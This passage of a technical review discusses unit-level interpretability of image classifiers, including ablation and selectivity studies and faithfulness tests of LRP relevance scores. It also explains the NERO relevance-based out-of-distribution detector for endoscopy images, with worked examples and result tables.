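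Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's test loss rose. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

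Their measure of damage covers all classes at once, which can hide large damage to single classes, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Selectivity was again a poor guide to the overall damage but a good guide to the damage to the worst-affected class.

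Chance alone does not explain the effect, because the damage was less concentrated on particular classes when Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units instead. But the worst of 365 results is bound to look bad partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) reduced this problem by ranking units on training images and measuring the damage on others. They studied a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place and tested how well it could tell each class from all the rest, where guessing gives 50 percent. For "ski resort", the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees:

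| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important | 64.0 | |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| All except those 20 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The other classes behaved similarly. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

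Each class depends mainly on a small group of units, but classes must share units. With 20 places for each of 365 classes and only 512 units, the average unit is among the 20 most important for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that matched a concept best were those important to many classes. A unit that detects snow, for example, helps identify ski resorts and other scenes.

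### Training networks with less selective units

Removing a unit from a finished network shows whether that network depends on it, but another network might learn the task without any such unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α · average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, an α of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. With an α of −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. A smaller ResNet trained on ten classes lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its average selectivity fell to a twentieth of its usual level. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy much more. With an α of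 5, the ResNet-18's accuracy dropped to about 25 percent.

A network could avoid the penalty by spreading a class's signal over several units, none of them selective on its own. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. The penalty reduced this maximum in most layers, but hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. This is unsurprising because the output layer has to compute the class scores from weighted sums of the features. The experiment is therefore good evidence that early and middle layers can work without selective units, but weaker evidence about the feature layer.

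Selective units may still help a network learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that a penalty on class selectivity strong enough to ruin a network has a negligible effect if it starts after the first few passes through the training data. The paper concludes that class-selective neurons in early and middle layers are needed early in training and remain afterwards although they are no longer needed.

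None of these studies measured relevance, and most of the evidence for specialisation comes from networks with hundreds of classes, where units have to be shared. The NERO experiment used only three healthy landmarks, so each of the 512 units could serve a single class. Chhetri and colleagues report that relevance patterns differed between classes, but their published plots compare a healthy class with an abnormal one that the network had not learned, so they do not show how units are divided among the healthy classes.

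### Units with several meanings

A unit with positive relevance for two classes may detect something the classes share or two unrelated things, and a class profile cannot show which. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases by looking at the layer below, assuming that each thing a unit detects depends on its own set of lower units.

For each unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most. On each image, they used gradient times activation to propagate the unit's own activation, instead of a class score, one layer down, which gave a list of lower-layer relevances. They clustered these lists and used each cluster's average to define a "virtual" unit. To find out which of the unit's meanings was active in a new image, they computed the image's list and chose the virtual unit with the nearest average.

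Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the feature layers of three ResNets. One unit responded to both hairy dogs and mazes, and another to both lipstick and boars. PURE separated the two meanings in each case. Other units had only one apparent meaning, such as lines or the structure of coral.

Clustering the activations of the whole layer is simpler but worked less well, because those activations reflect everything in the picture. For example, one unit responds to vegetation on the horizon. Two pictures with such vegetation can both activate this unit but have quite different activations in the rest of the layer if one also contains an aeroplane and the other a boat. The lower-layer relevances are mostly unaffected by the aeroplane and the boat, because these contribute little to the unit's activation.

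To compare the methods, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered for the unit and used the image model CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. PURE's clusters were more clearly separated than clusters based on activations, and almost as clearly separated as clusters based on the crops' visual similarity in another image model. No people judged the results. The method also needs the number of meanings in advance, so if it is set to find two, it will split even a unit that has only one.

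PURE could improve class profiles by first assigning each image to a virtual unit, then averaging relevance separately for each unit. The unit that responds to both dogs and mazes would then have two profiles, each easier to interpret than the original.

It is unclear how often this is necessary. Recent research on language models suggests that units with several meanings are less common than many researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*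 (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are additional networks trained to split a model's activations into more interpretable features.

These results may not apply to image classifiers. Arora and colleagues studied neurons in the small networks between a transformer's attention layers, where each neuron has its own activation function. The 384 feature values of DeiT-S have no activation function, and every layer modifies them, so there is less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning.

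### Testing many units at once

With 512 units and three classes, a profile table has 1,536 entries. If each were tested at the usual 5 percent level, about 77 would appear significant even if none reflected a real effect. Stricter thresholds avoid this, but a test of single units may then miss every unit in a group that carries the same information, because none of them adds much to the others.

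*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) addresses both problems with a method called CUTTIE, which tests groups of units before single ones:

1. Score every unit on every input, using either its activation or its relevance for each class.
2. Arrange the units in a tree, so that units with strongly correlated scores share a branch. Arrange the classes in a second tree by how similarly their measured outcomes vary.
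3. On separate data, test whether the scores of the whole layer carry information about differences between the classes' true outcomes.
4. If they do, test each of the two main branches, then the branches of any that pass, and so on. Below the top, a branch passes only if it carries information that the rest of the layer does not.
5. Repeat the procedure for smaller groups of classes, testing only branches that passed for the larger group.

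For step 4, the method predicts the outcomes and the branch's scores from the scores of all the other units. If the errors of the two predictions are correlated, the branch contains information about the outcomes that the other units don't. The thresholds are stricter for smaller branches. In a layer of 512 units tested at 5 percent, the p-value must be below 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.006 for a branch of 64 units and 0.0001 for a single unit. Each comparison between smaller groups of classes gets only a fraction of the 5 percent. If the p-values are valid, the probability of even one false finding across both trees is then at most 5 percent.

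Units that the test finds from activations carry information about the outcome, whether or not the network uses them, while units it finds from relevance are ones the network uses differently for different classes, in a way that is informative. A simulation checked this with 32 units. Sixteen detected patterns that affected the outcome, and the network used eight of those. It also used eight "shortcut" units whose patterns had no effect. Given enough data, the test on activations found all 16 informative units and the test on relevance found only the eight that the network also used, with an error rate close to 5 percent. Choosing the units with the highest average relevance instead included a wrong one in almost every run.

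In another version, pairs of informative units had patterns with a correlation of 0.9. The test found almost every pair as a group even in the smallest samples (200 inputs), but needed 4,000 inputs to reliably identify the individual units from relevance. When shortcuts were correlated with informative units that the network ignored, the test also wrongly selected the shortcuts in large samples, because they were proxies for the missing information.

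The researchers applied the method to a convolutional network that predicts how accessible stretches of zebrafish DNA are in 12 cell types. The method selected 112 of the network's 352 units. Selected units in the first layer were mostly specific to one cell type, while those in the next three layers often served groups of related types. Many of the patterns matched known binding sites of proteins that regulate genes, although the error guarantee covers only the selection of units, not this interpretation.

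The method has not been tried on images, but its guarantee holds for any type of input if the network is fixed, the tree is built without the test data and the test at each branch is valid. The true class labels would replace the DNA measurements, and the last step would be easier because people can inspect conditional maps of images directly.

The feature layer would nevertheless be a poor place to use the relevance test. With LRP-0, a unit's relevance for a class there is its activation times a constant. Unless that constant is exactly zero, multiplying by it does not change the information in the activation, so the relevance test would measure practically the same thing as the activation test and could not separate units that the network uses from those that are merely informative. That distinction would require a lower layer, where relevance also depends on the other units.

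Another obstacle is that Chhetri and colleagues had only 600 test images of the three healthy landmarks, so it would be difficult to predict one unit's scores from those of 511 others. Several of these images may also show the same patient, but the test assumes that its inputs are independent. If the test found no effect, that would therefore be weak evidence that the unit has no role.

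## How faithful per-neuron relevance is

A relevance score is faithful if it matches what the network uses. Samek and colleagues test this by disturbing the features that an explanation picks out. If these are the right features, disturbing them should harm the prediction. Conservation follows from the arithmetic of the propagation rules, so it is not evidence that the individual shares of relevance are right.

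The four-neuron example for "pylorus" shows why. Its logit was 2.7, and LRP-0 gave the neurons relevances of 0, 3, 0 and −0.5, with 0.2 for the bias. A rule that divides the logit equally among the neurons would give each 0.675. These shares also add up to 2.7, and dividing them equally at each earlier layer, down to the pixels, would preserve that total. But neuron A would receive a quarter of the logit although its weight to this class is zero, and neuron D would receive positive relevance although it lowers the logit. On VGG-16, all six rules that Gibaru and Nyiri compared conserved the logit to within rounding error, yet their scores on a deletion test ranged from 0.05, barely above a random map, to 0.43.

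### Deleting neurons

The most direct test is to remove neurons in order of relevance and record how the output changes. At the feature layer, with LRP-0 and a logit as the start value, setting a neuron to zero changes the logit by exactly the neuron's relevance. A perfect score at this layer therefore only confirms that the code works.

The result depends on the replacement value, just as attributions depend on the baseline. Suppose neuron B has an activation of 2, a weight of 1.5 and an average activation of 1.8 over the training images. Setting its activation to zero lowers the logit by 3, but setting it to the average lowers the logit by only 0.3. Neuron C has a weight of 2.5 but an activation of zero, so it has no relevance. If its average activation is 0.4, setting its activation to that average raises the logit by 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many apparent failures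 of attribution methods to unstated choices of this kind.

In lower layers, relevance and the effect of removal can differ even when a neuron is removed by setting its output to zero. Suppose two neurons each contribute 3 to a third neuron, which has a bias of −5. The third neuron outputs 1, which is added unchanged to the logit. Removing either or both of the first two neurons switches the third off and lowers the logit by 1. LRP-0 gives each of the two a relevance of 3 and the bias −5, while z⁺ gives each neuron 0.5. Two shares that add up to 1 cannot match the effects of the two single removals, which add up to 2.

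Shapley values deal with such cases by averaging over the orders in which one could remove the neurons, which gives 0.5 each here. In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou, in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this idea to whole networks:

1. Choose a measure of performance, such as accuracy on a set of images.
2. Put all the filters in a random order and remove them one by one, replacing each filter's output with its average over validation images.
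3. Record how much performance drops at each removal.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the drops for each filter.

The Shapley value of filter *i* is the average of V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S), where V is the performance and S is the set of filters left after *i* is removed. Suppose a network has two duplicate filters, and its accuracy is 80 percent with either or both of them and 10 percent with neither. Removing just one doesn't change the accuracy, so both would look useless if filters were tested one at a time, but each has a Shapley value of 35 percentage points.

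Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters before its output layer, far too many to try every combination. Ghorbani and Zou therefore ended each run once accuracy had collapsed, and took further samples only for filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 percent. Removing 20 lowered it to 8 percent, and removing 30 lowered it to chance level. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

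They also ranked filters by their Shapley value for single classes, such as "zebra" and "carousel", and compared this ranking with simpler ones based on the strength of a filter's response, the size of its weights, or the effect of removing it alone. Accuracy on the class fell fastest when they removed filters in the order of the Shapley ranking. Conductance, the path-based measure of Dhamdhere and colleagues, did better than the simpler rankings but needed about twice as many filters as Shapley values to reduce overall accuracy to chance. For "carousel", accuracy fell to 8 percent after removing the top 20 filters by Shapley value, and to 40 percent after removing the top 20 by conductance.

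This comparison favours Shapley values, because they estimate the quantity that the test measures. They also describe a filter's importance over a whole dataset, whereas relevance describes a single image. Ghorbani and Zou did not include LRP. The closest evidence for LRP-0 is the single-filter removal test of Dhamdhere and colleagues, in which gradient times activation did best, partly because the test favoured it.

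Another problem with all deletion tests is that removing units may put the network in a state it never encountered in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a specified set of interventions within some tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the states those interventions produce. Most image classifiers fail the second condition. Ghorbani and Zou did train a face classifier while randomly switching off filters. It withstood removals better than the ordinary version, but losing its top 30 filters still ruined its performance. A lack of training with missing filters therefore does not fully explain why a few filters matter so much.

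Few recent tests score hidden units. The test by Xiong and colleagues, in which joint relevance did best, measures interactions between channels and doesn't rank single neurons. On VGG-16, the drop in output after removing both channels in a pair had a correlation of only 0.04 with their measure of interaction, and the channels' summed activations had practically no correlation with it. So even a measurement of one causal effect can be a poor guide to another.

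### Deleting pixels

The usual test for relevance maps carried down to the image is to edit patches of pixels. Gibaru and Nyiri blurred 16 × 16 pixel patches one at a time, from most to least relevant, then repeated the process in the opposite order. If the map is good, the output falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two curves, and a random map scores about zero.

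*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) measured the same difference for vision transformers, setting the 196 patches to zero one at a time. On ImageNet photographs, LRP scored 0.34. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, scored 0.27, and the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.38.

A blurred or blackened image is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop because the image is damaged rather than because evidence was removed. Blurring at least preserves the colours. Retraining the network on the edited images is another option, but it tests a different network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that two very different methods, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, both did worse than a random baseline in this retraining test.

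The network can also give the same output for an edited image but reach it differently. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore compares the hidden activations for the edited and original images to check whether the network still reaches its answer in a similar way. This test uses neuron activations, but it still evaluates scores assigned to pixels.

High scores do not guarantee useful explanations either. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that three common faithfulness measures, including deletion, are poor predictors of how useful attribution methods are in practice. *NObSP* (2026) concludes that no single measure is neutral between families of methods, and it reports several and describes the bias of each.

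### Randomising the weights

An explanation that depends on what a network has learned should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this dependence by randomising the layers cumulatively from the output downwards, randomising one layer at a time, and training networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks trained on shuffled labels memorised them but did no better than guessing on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

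They compared maps using rank correlations and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, barely changed. The latter resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network.

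For gradient times input, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the values. When they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar to the originals, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with signs kept fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP-0 in ReLU networks, was the only form of LRP in their main experiments.

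The feature layer shows why the sign matters. Randomising the output layer leaves every activation unchanged but replaces the weights with unrelated ones. The new signed relevances are, on average, uncorrelated with the old ones. But a neuron with an activation of 6 will still usually have a larger absolute relevance than one with an activation of 0.1, because the activation is a factor in both the old and the new relevance. The two lists would therefore look similar if compared by absolute value, even though LRP-0 follows the new weights exactly.

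### Changing the class

Sixt and colleagues extended the randomisation test to many propagation rules on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With most rules, including z⁺, randomising the upper layers barely changed the maps. In a simpler test, they left the network unchanged and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The z⁺ maps for the two classes were almost identical, with an SSIM close to 1, while the methods that passed scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, VGG-16's z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable.

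Their explanation is that repeatedly dividing relevance into non-negative shares works like repeated averaging. Take layers of two neurons. In every step, neuron 1 sends 70 percent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 percent to the second, and neuron 2 sends 40 and 60 percent. The table shows where one unit of relevance ends up:

| Steps down | All relevance starts at neuron 1 | All relevance starts at neuron 2 |
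|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 6 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.571, 0.429 |

Each step shrinks the difference between the columns to 30 percent of its previous size. After six steps, the result hardly depends on where the relevance started, so it hardly depends on the class. Each step multiplies the list of relevances by a non-negative matrix. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting list into the same map apart from an overall factor.

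Negative shares can prevent this. If neuron 1 sends shares of 1.5 and −0.5 and neuron 2 sends shares of −0.2 and 1.2, the difference grows by a factor of 1.7 at each step. This growth may be why signed rules tend to be noisy, since it amplifies small differences as well as meaningful ones.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect directly by replacing the relevances in an upper layer with two random lists, propagating both downwards and calculating the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means that the two results point in the same direction. The cosine reached at least 0.99 for every rule they tested except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 converged despite its negative shares. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but gave noisy maps.

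Using LRP-0 for the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ for the convolutions, much as Samek and colleagues recommend, helped only partly. On VGG-16, the maps changed when the weights were randomised, but mostly whole regions became brighter or darker, and the detail within them changed little. On ResNet-50, the problem remained. Average pooling sends the same list of gradients to all 49 positions of the last feature map, and a few 3 × 3 convolutions can mix positions across such a small map.

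This affects conditional maps, which start from one channel and usually pass through many layers of z⁺ on the way to the pixels. Two channels' maps can still highlight different regions, as those for the woodpecker's spots and red stripe did, but the fine detail within a region should depend much less on the chosen channel. Relevance in the feature layer is not affected, because it is only one step from the output.

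### The objection to randomisation tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, including several inventors of LRP, objected to ranking methods by these randomisation tests. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each method rated highest. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which had done better on the randomisation tests. They give three reasons for the reversal.

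One problem is that noise scores well under SSIM. The formula contains the covariance of the two maps, which is about zero for unrelated random patterns. A method that produced fresh noise for every network would therefore get a nearly perfect score without explaining anything. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the gradient-based methods benefit.

A partly randomised network may also still behave much like the original. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution in the last block of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their old values, because the skip connection carried the earlier features past the random layer. The LRP map also stayed almost the same, as a faithful explanation should when the network's behaviour stays similar. LRP could separate the two routes, and only the part that had passed through the random layer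 changed much.

The last reason is that strongly active neurons tend to stay influential whatever the weights above them are. If two equally large groups of neurons have random weights and one group is at least ten times as active as the other, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the less active group at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more. Parts of the image that produce weak features, such as a smooth lake, therefore remain irrelevant after randomisation.

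The outcome of the randomisation test also depends on how one draws the random weights, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), and on the task, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether an explanation responds to the weights at all. They reject only its use for ranking methods that pass.

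These objections are convincing for the randomisation test but not for the class test, because explaining a different class leaves the trained network intact. A fixed set of strong features can explain why two maps are similar, but not why they are nearly identical. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results by treating such maps as representations of the input information that the network used, rather than as scores for each input. On that reading, a z⁺ map can correctly show where the evidence is without showing which class it favours.

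### Measurements on current networks

In a November 2026 comparison, Gibaru and Nyiri measured several of these properties for the same rules on VGG-16. Their "activity-weighted" rule sends more of an active neuron's relevance to its positive contributions. LRP-αβ includes their correction for neurons whose contributions all have the same sign.

| Rule | Patch deletion score | Relevance on the animal (%) | Logit assigned to biases (%) | Correlation between maps of the top two classes | Change from tiny noise (%) |
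|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 73.6 | 92 | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| z⁺ | 0.431 | 81.6 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | 0.431 | 85.5 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.073 |
| Activity-weighted | 0.419 | 78.5 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.329 | 64.2 | 9 | 1.00 | not reported |
| Random map | −0.001 | 57.7 | | | |

The columns use different sets of photographs. The animals cover about 58 percent of their pictures, so a random map puts about that share of its relevance on them.

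The deletion score and the class correlation favour opposite rules. LRP-0 was the only rule whose map depended noticeably on the class, but it scored barely above chance on deletion. Its positive and negative pixel values largely cancel within a patch, so the patch totals the test uses contain little information. The maps that scored best on deletion ranked the pixels almost identically for the network's first and second choices. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that deletion rewards maps that cover the object. A map can do that without explaining why the network chose one breed of dog over another.

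The noise test added random values with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. The logit changed by a median of 0.000005, but 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU units switched on or off, and a different input became the largest in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The LRP-0 maps changed about 14 to 25 times as much as the other maps, which fits the proof that LRP-0 relevances jump when a ReLU switches.

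Relevance in the feature layer does not have this instability if the start value is a logit or a difference of logits. A pooled activation changes gradually with the pixels, even when a ReLU below it switches, and its weight is constant, so the relevance cannot jump. LRP-0's poor results on VGG-16 are for maps propagated through the whole network, so they are no reason to avoid the rule in the last step.

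The ranking also changes with the network. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, LRP-0 and a corrected version of z⁺ both scored 0.216 on patch deletion. The activity-weighted rule did best, with 0.249, and plain gradient times input scored 0.063. When Gibaru and Nyiri kept the 10 percent of pixels that each rule ranked most relevant and blurred the rest, the network still classified 47 percent of photographs correctly with the activity-weighted rule and 41 percent with the corrected z⁺. A rule chosen on VGG-16 may therefore be a poor choice for a network with negative activations, such as ConvNeXt-Tiny.

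### Planting a known feature

We usually don't know which parts of an image a trained classifier uses, so another kind of test relies on a task designed to make the answer known. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation also passed, although it had failed the original randomisation test.

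Success on such a task may not carry over to ordinary photographs, where the evidence for two classes often lies in the same pixels. The planted feature can also reveal a failure that deletion would miss, as in the small network that Hesse and colleagues trained to detect the absence of a green pixel.

For hidden units, the nearest equivalent is the simulation with 32 units described earlier. Xiong and colleagues instead planted a feature at a known time step. Their recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, read 100 inputs, of which only the 80th determined the label, and it classified every sequence correctly. When relevance was scaled to a constant total, it was by far the highest at step 80. Without that scaling, their rule could increase relevance by half with each step back in time. The earliest inputs then received enormous scores, although they were the same in every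 sequence, and these scores hid the importance of step 80. Conserving total relevance cannot by itself make a rule faithful.

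## NERO: detecting unfamiliar images from feature-layer relevance

A classifier trained to tell the pylorus, the Z-line and the cecum apart will label any image as one of the three, even an image of a polyp. Its softmax probabilities always add up to one, so it cannot output "none of these", and it may assign a high probability to the wrong label. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection adds a score that measures how much an image differs from the training data. Chhetri and colleagues compute this score from the relevances in the feature layer.

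Chhetri and colleagues' method, NERO, is post hoc, meaning it works on a trained classifier without retraining it and needs no examples of unfamiliar images. This is useful for rare diseases, which have few labelled images. They treat healthy tissue as in-distribution (ID) and diseased or treated tissue as out-of-distribution (OOD). If an image's score exceeds a threshold, it goes to a specialist. Otherwise, the classifier labels it as usual.

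### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD image as more unusual than a random ID image. *In or Out?* (2023) counts ties as half. Suppose four healthy (ID) images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four abnormal (OOD) images score 4, 5, 7 and 8. The abnormal image scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

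AUROC takes all thresholds into account, but a hospital has to pick one. FPR95 is the false positive rate, or the percentage of OOD images accepted, at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of the ID images. Lower is better. A "false positive" here is an abnormal image that passes as healthy, which a doctor would call a false negative.

Papers differ on which group they call positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of benchmarks, uses the ID images, while *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), its medical counterpart, uses the OOD images. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it can change FPR95, which fixes the percentage of positive images caught. Chhetri and colleagues do not specify their choice. *DBMF* (Yue, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) reuses their results and counts ID images as positive. Every FPR95 that Chhetri and colleagues report for their first dataset is a multiple of 0.02 percent, or one in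 5,000, which supports this reading because that dataset has 5,000 OOD images.

### From relevances to a score

NERO starts with the LRP-0 relevance of each unit in the feature layer, summed over all classes:

rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · ŷₖ

Here zₖ is the logit of class *k*, including its bias bₖ, and ŷₖ is the network's prediction for that class. The bias relevance is

rᵦ = Σₖ (bₖ / zₖ) · ŷₖ

Chhetri and colleagues keep the bias relevance separate because it differs in size from the other relevances. The units' relevances form a list *r*.

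The next step shortens this list by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training images' lists vary most. If the columns of a matrix *P* contain the leading directions, the shortened list is

q(x) = r(x)P

Chhetri and colleagues use this step to reduce noise and redundancy, but do not report how many directions they kept. The projection drops directions in which the training images hardly vary, so it can remove the main difference between an unfamiliar image and the training images.

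Each class then gets a centroid, the average shortened list of its nₖ training images:

μₖ = (1 / nₖ) Σᵢ q(xᵢ)

A new image's distance to the nearest centroid shows how far its relevances are from the typical pattern of any class:

D(x) = minₖ ‖q(x) − μₖ‖

NERO adds the absolute bias relevance, multiplied by a weight λ:

S₀(x) = D(x) + λ|rᵦ(x)|

λ = average distance to the centroid / average |rᵦ|

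Both averages are over the training images, so the two terms contribute equally for a typical training image.

Finally, NERO multiplies the sum by the activations of the *K* units with the smallest absolute relevance for this image:

S(x) = (D(x) + λ|rᵦ(x)|) · Σ |âⱼ(x)|, summed over those *K* units

The hat means that the activations are normalised, though the paper does not specify how. Chhetri and colleagues reason that the most relevant units specialise in features of the training classes, so signs of an unfamiliar input may appear in the less relevant units. Neuron A in the earlier "pylorus" example had an activation of 6 but no weight to that class. If its weights to the other classes were also zero, it could respond strongly to an unfamiliar pattern without changing any logit. The last factor would include this response, which the distance leaves out.

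The following example has two centroids, (4, 1) and (0, 3), and a λ of 4. This λ would result from an average training distance of 0.8 and an average absolute bias relevance of 0.2.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position after projection | (3.6, 1.3) | (1.5, −1) |
| Distance to (4, 1) | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Distance to (0, 3) | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Absolute bias relevance | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Nearest distance plus weighted bias relevance | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 3.2 + 2.0 = 5.2 |
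| Activations of the least relevant units | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Final score | 0.78 | 4.7 |

With a threshold of 2, NERO would accept image 1 and flag image 2. The last factor can also reverse the ranking of two images. A third image whose first two terms sum to 2.0 and whose last factor is 0.3 would score 0.6, so it would rank as more familiar than image 1 even though its first two terms put it further from the training data.

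### Results on endoscopy images

Chhetri and colleagues tested NERO on two public datasets. Kvasir-v2 has 1,000 images in each of eight classes. The three classes of healthy landmarks are ID, with 2,400 images for training and 600 for testing. The five OOD classes are esophagitis (inflammation of the gullet), polyps, ulcerative colitis, polyps that a doctor has dyed and lifted for removal, and the dyed margins left after a removal.

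GastroVision has 8,000 images in 27 classes of 6 to 1,467 images each. Eleven classes of normal findings and landmarks are ID, with 3,804 training and 955 test images. The other 16 show diseases and treatments and provide 3,241 OOD images.

Both networks had already learned to classify ordinary photographs. Chhetri and colleagues fine-tuned them on the healthy classes, with 20 passes through the training data for Kvasir-v2 and 50 for GastroVision. They then compared NERO with ten other post-hoc detectors. Each cell gives AUROC followed by FPR95, in percent:

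| Method | What the score uses | ResNet-18, Kvasir-v2 | ResNet-18, GastroVision | DeiT-S, Kvasir-v2 | DeiT-S, GastroVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Highest softmax probability | 90.3 / 41.7 | 66.9 / 90.6 | 87.1 / 40.2 | 70.0 / 90.7 |
| ODIN | Probabilities and gradients | 91.8 / 35.4 | 69.8 / 79.3 | 88.4 / 36.4 | 73.4 / 83.7 |
| Energy | Log of the summed exponentials of the logits | 88.9 / 52.4 | 70.3 / 79.8 | 85.8 / 44.0 | 75.4 / 83.7 |
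| Entropy | Spread of the probabilities | 90.4 / 41.9 | 67.4 / 87.3 | 87.2 / 39.9 | 70.3 / 90.2 |
| MaxLogit | Highest logit | 88.9 / 52.4 | 70.1 / 80.4 | 85.8 / 44.0 | 75.1 / 84.2 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to class averages, adjusted for how features vary together | 84.1 / 54.1 | 65.9 / 89.7 | 94.5 / 21.9 | 75.7 / 81.4 |
| ViM | Features, logits and probabilities | 90.6 / 41.1 | 72.7 / 77.0 | 93.9 / 24.4 | 76.7 / 78.4 |
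| NECO | Principal components of the features | 89.6 / 47.9 | 79.8 / 71.6 | 88.3 / 37.6 | 77.0 / 81.9 |
| Energy + ReAct | Energy after capping large activations | 86.6 / 53.8 | 61.9 / 83.9 | 83.5 / 46.8 | 73.4 / 83.2 |
| GradNorm | Size of the gradients | 85.3 / 54.7 | 62.6 / 90.5 | 71.3 / 57.8 | 54.9 / 88.7 |
| NERO | Relevances and activations | 90.8 / 28.8 | 76.0 / 74.3 | 92.7 / 19.0 | 82.0 / 76.7 |

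NERO has the best FPR95 in three of the four settings, but the best AUROC only for DeiT-S on GastroVision. Its advantage is clearest with ResNet-18 on Kvasir-v2, where it accepts 1,442 of the 5,000 abnormal images as healthy, compared with 1,772 for ODIN, the next best. None of the methods would be a reliable safeguard on GastroVision. With DeiT-S, NERO is best on both measures but still accepts about 77 percent of the abnormal images.

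Some of these differences may be due to chance. On Kvasir-v2, the 95 percent threshold depends on only the 30 healthy test images with the highest scores, and Chhetri and colleagues report a single result per setting, without repeated training runs.

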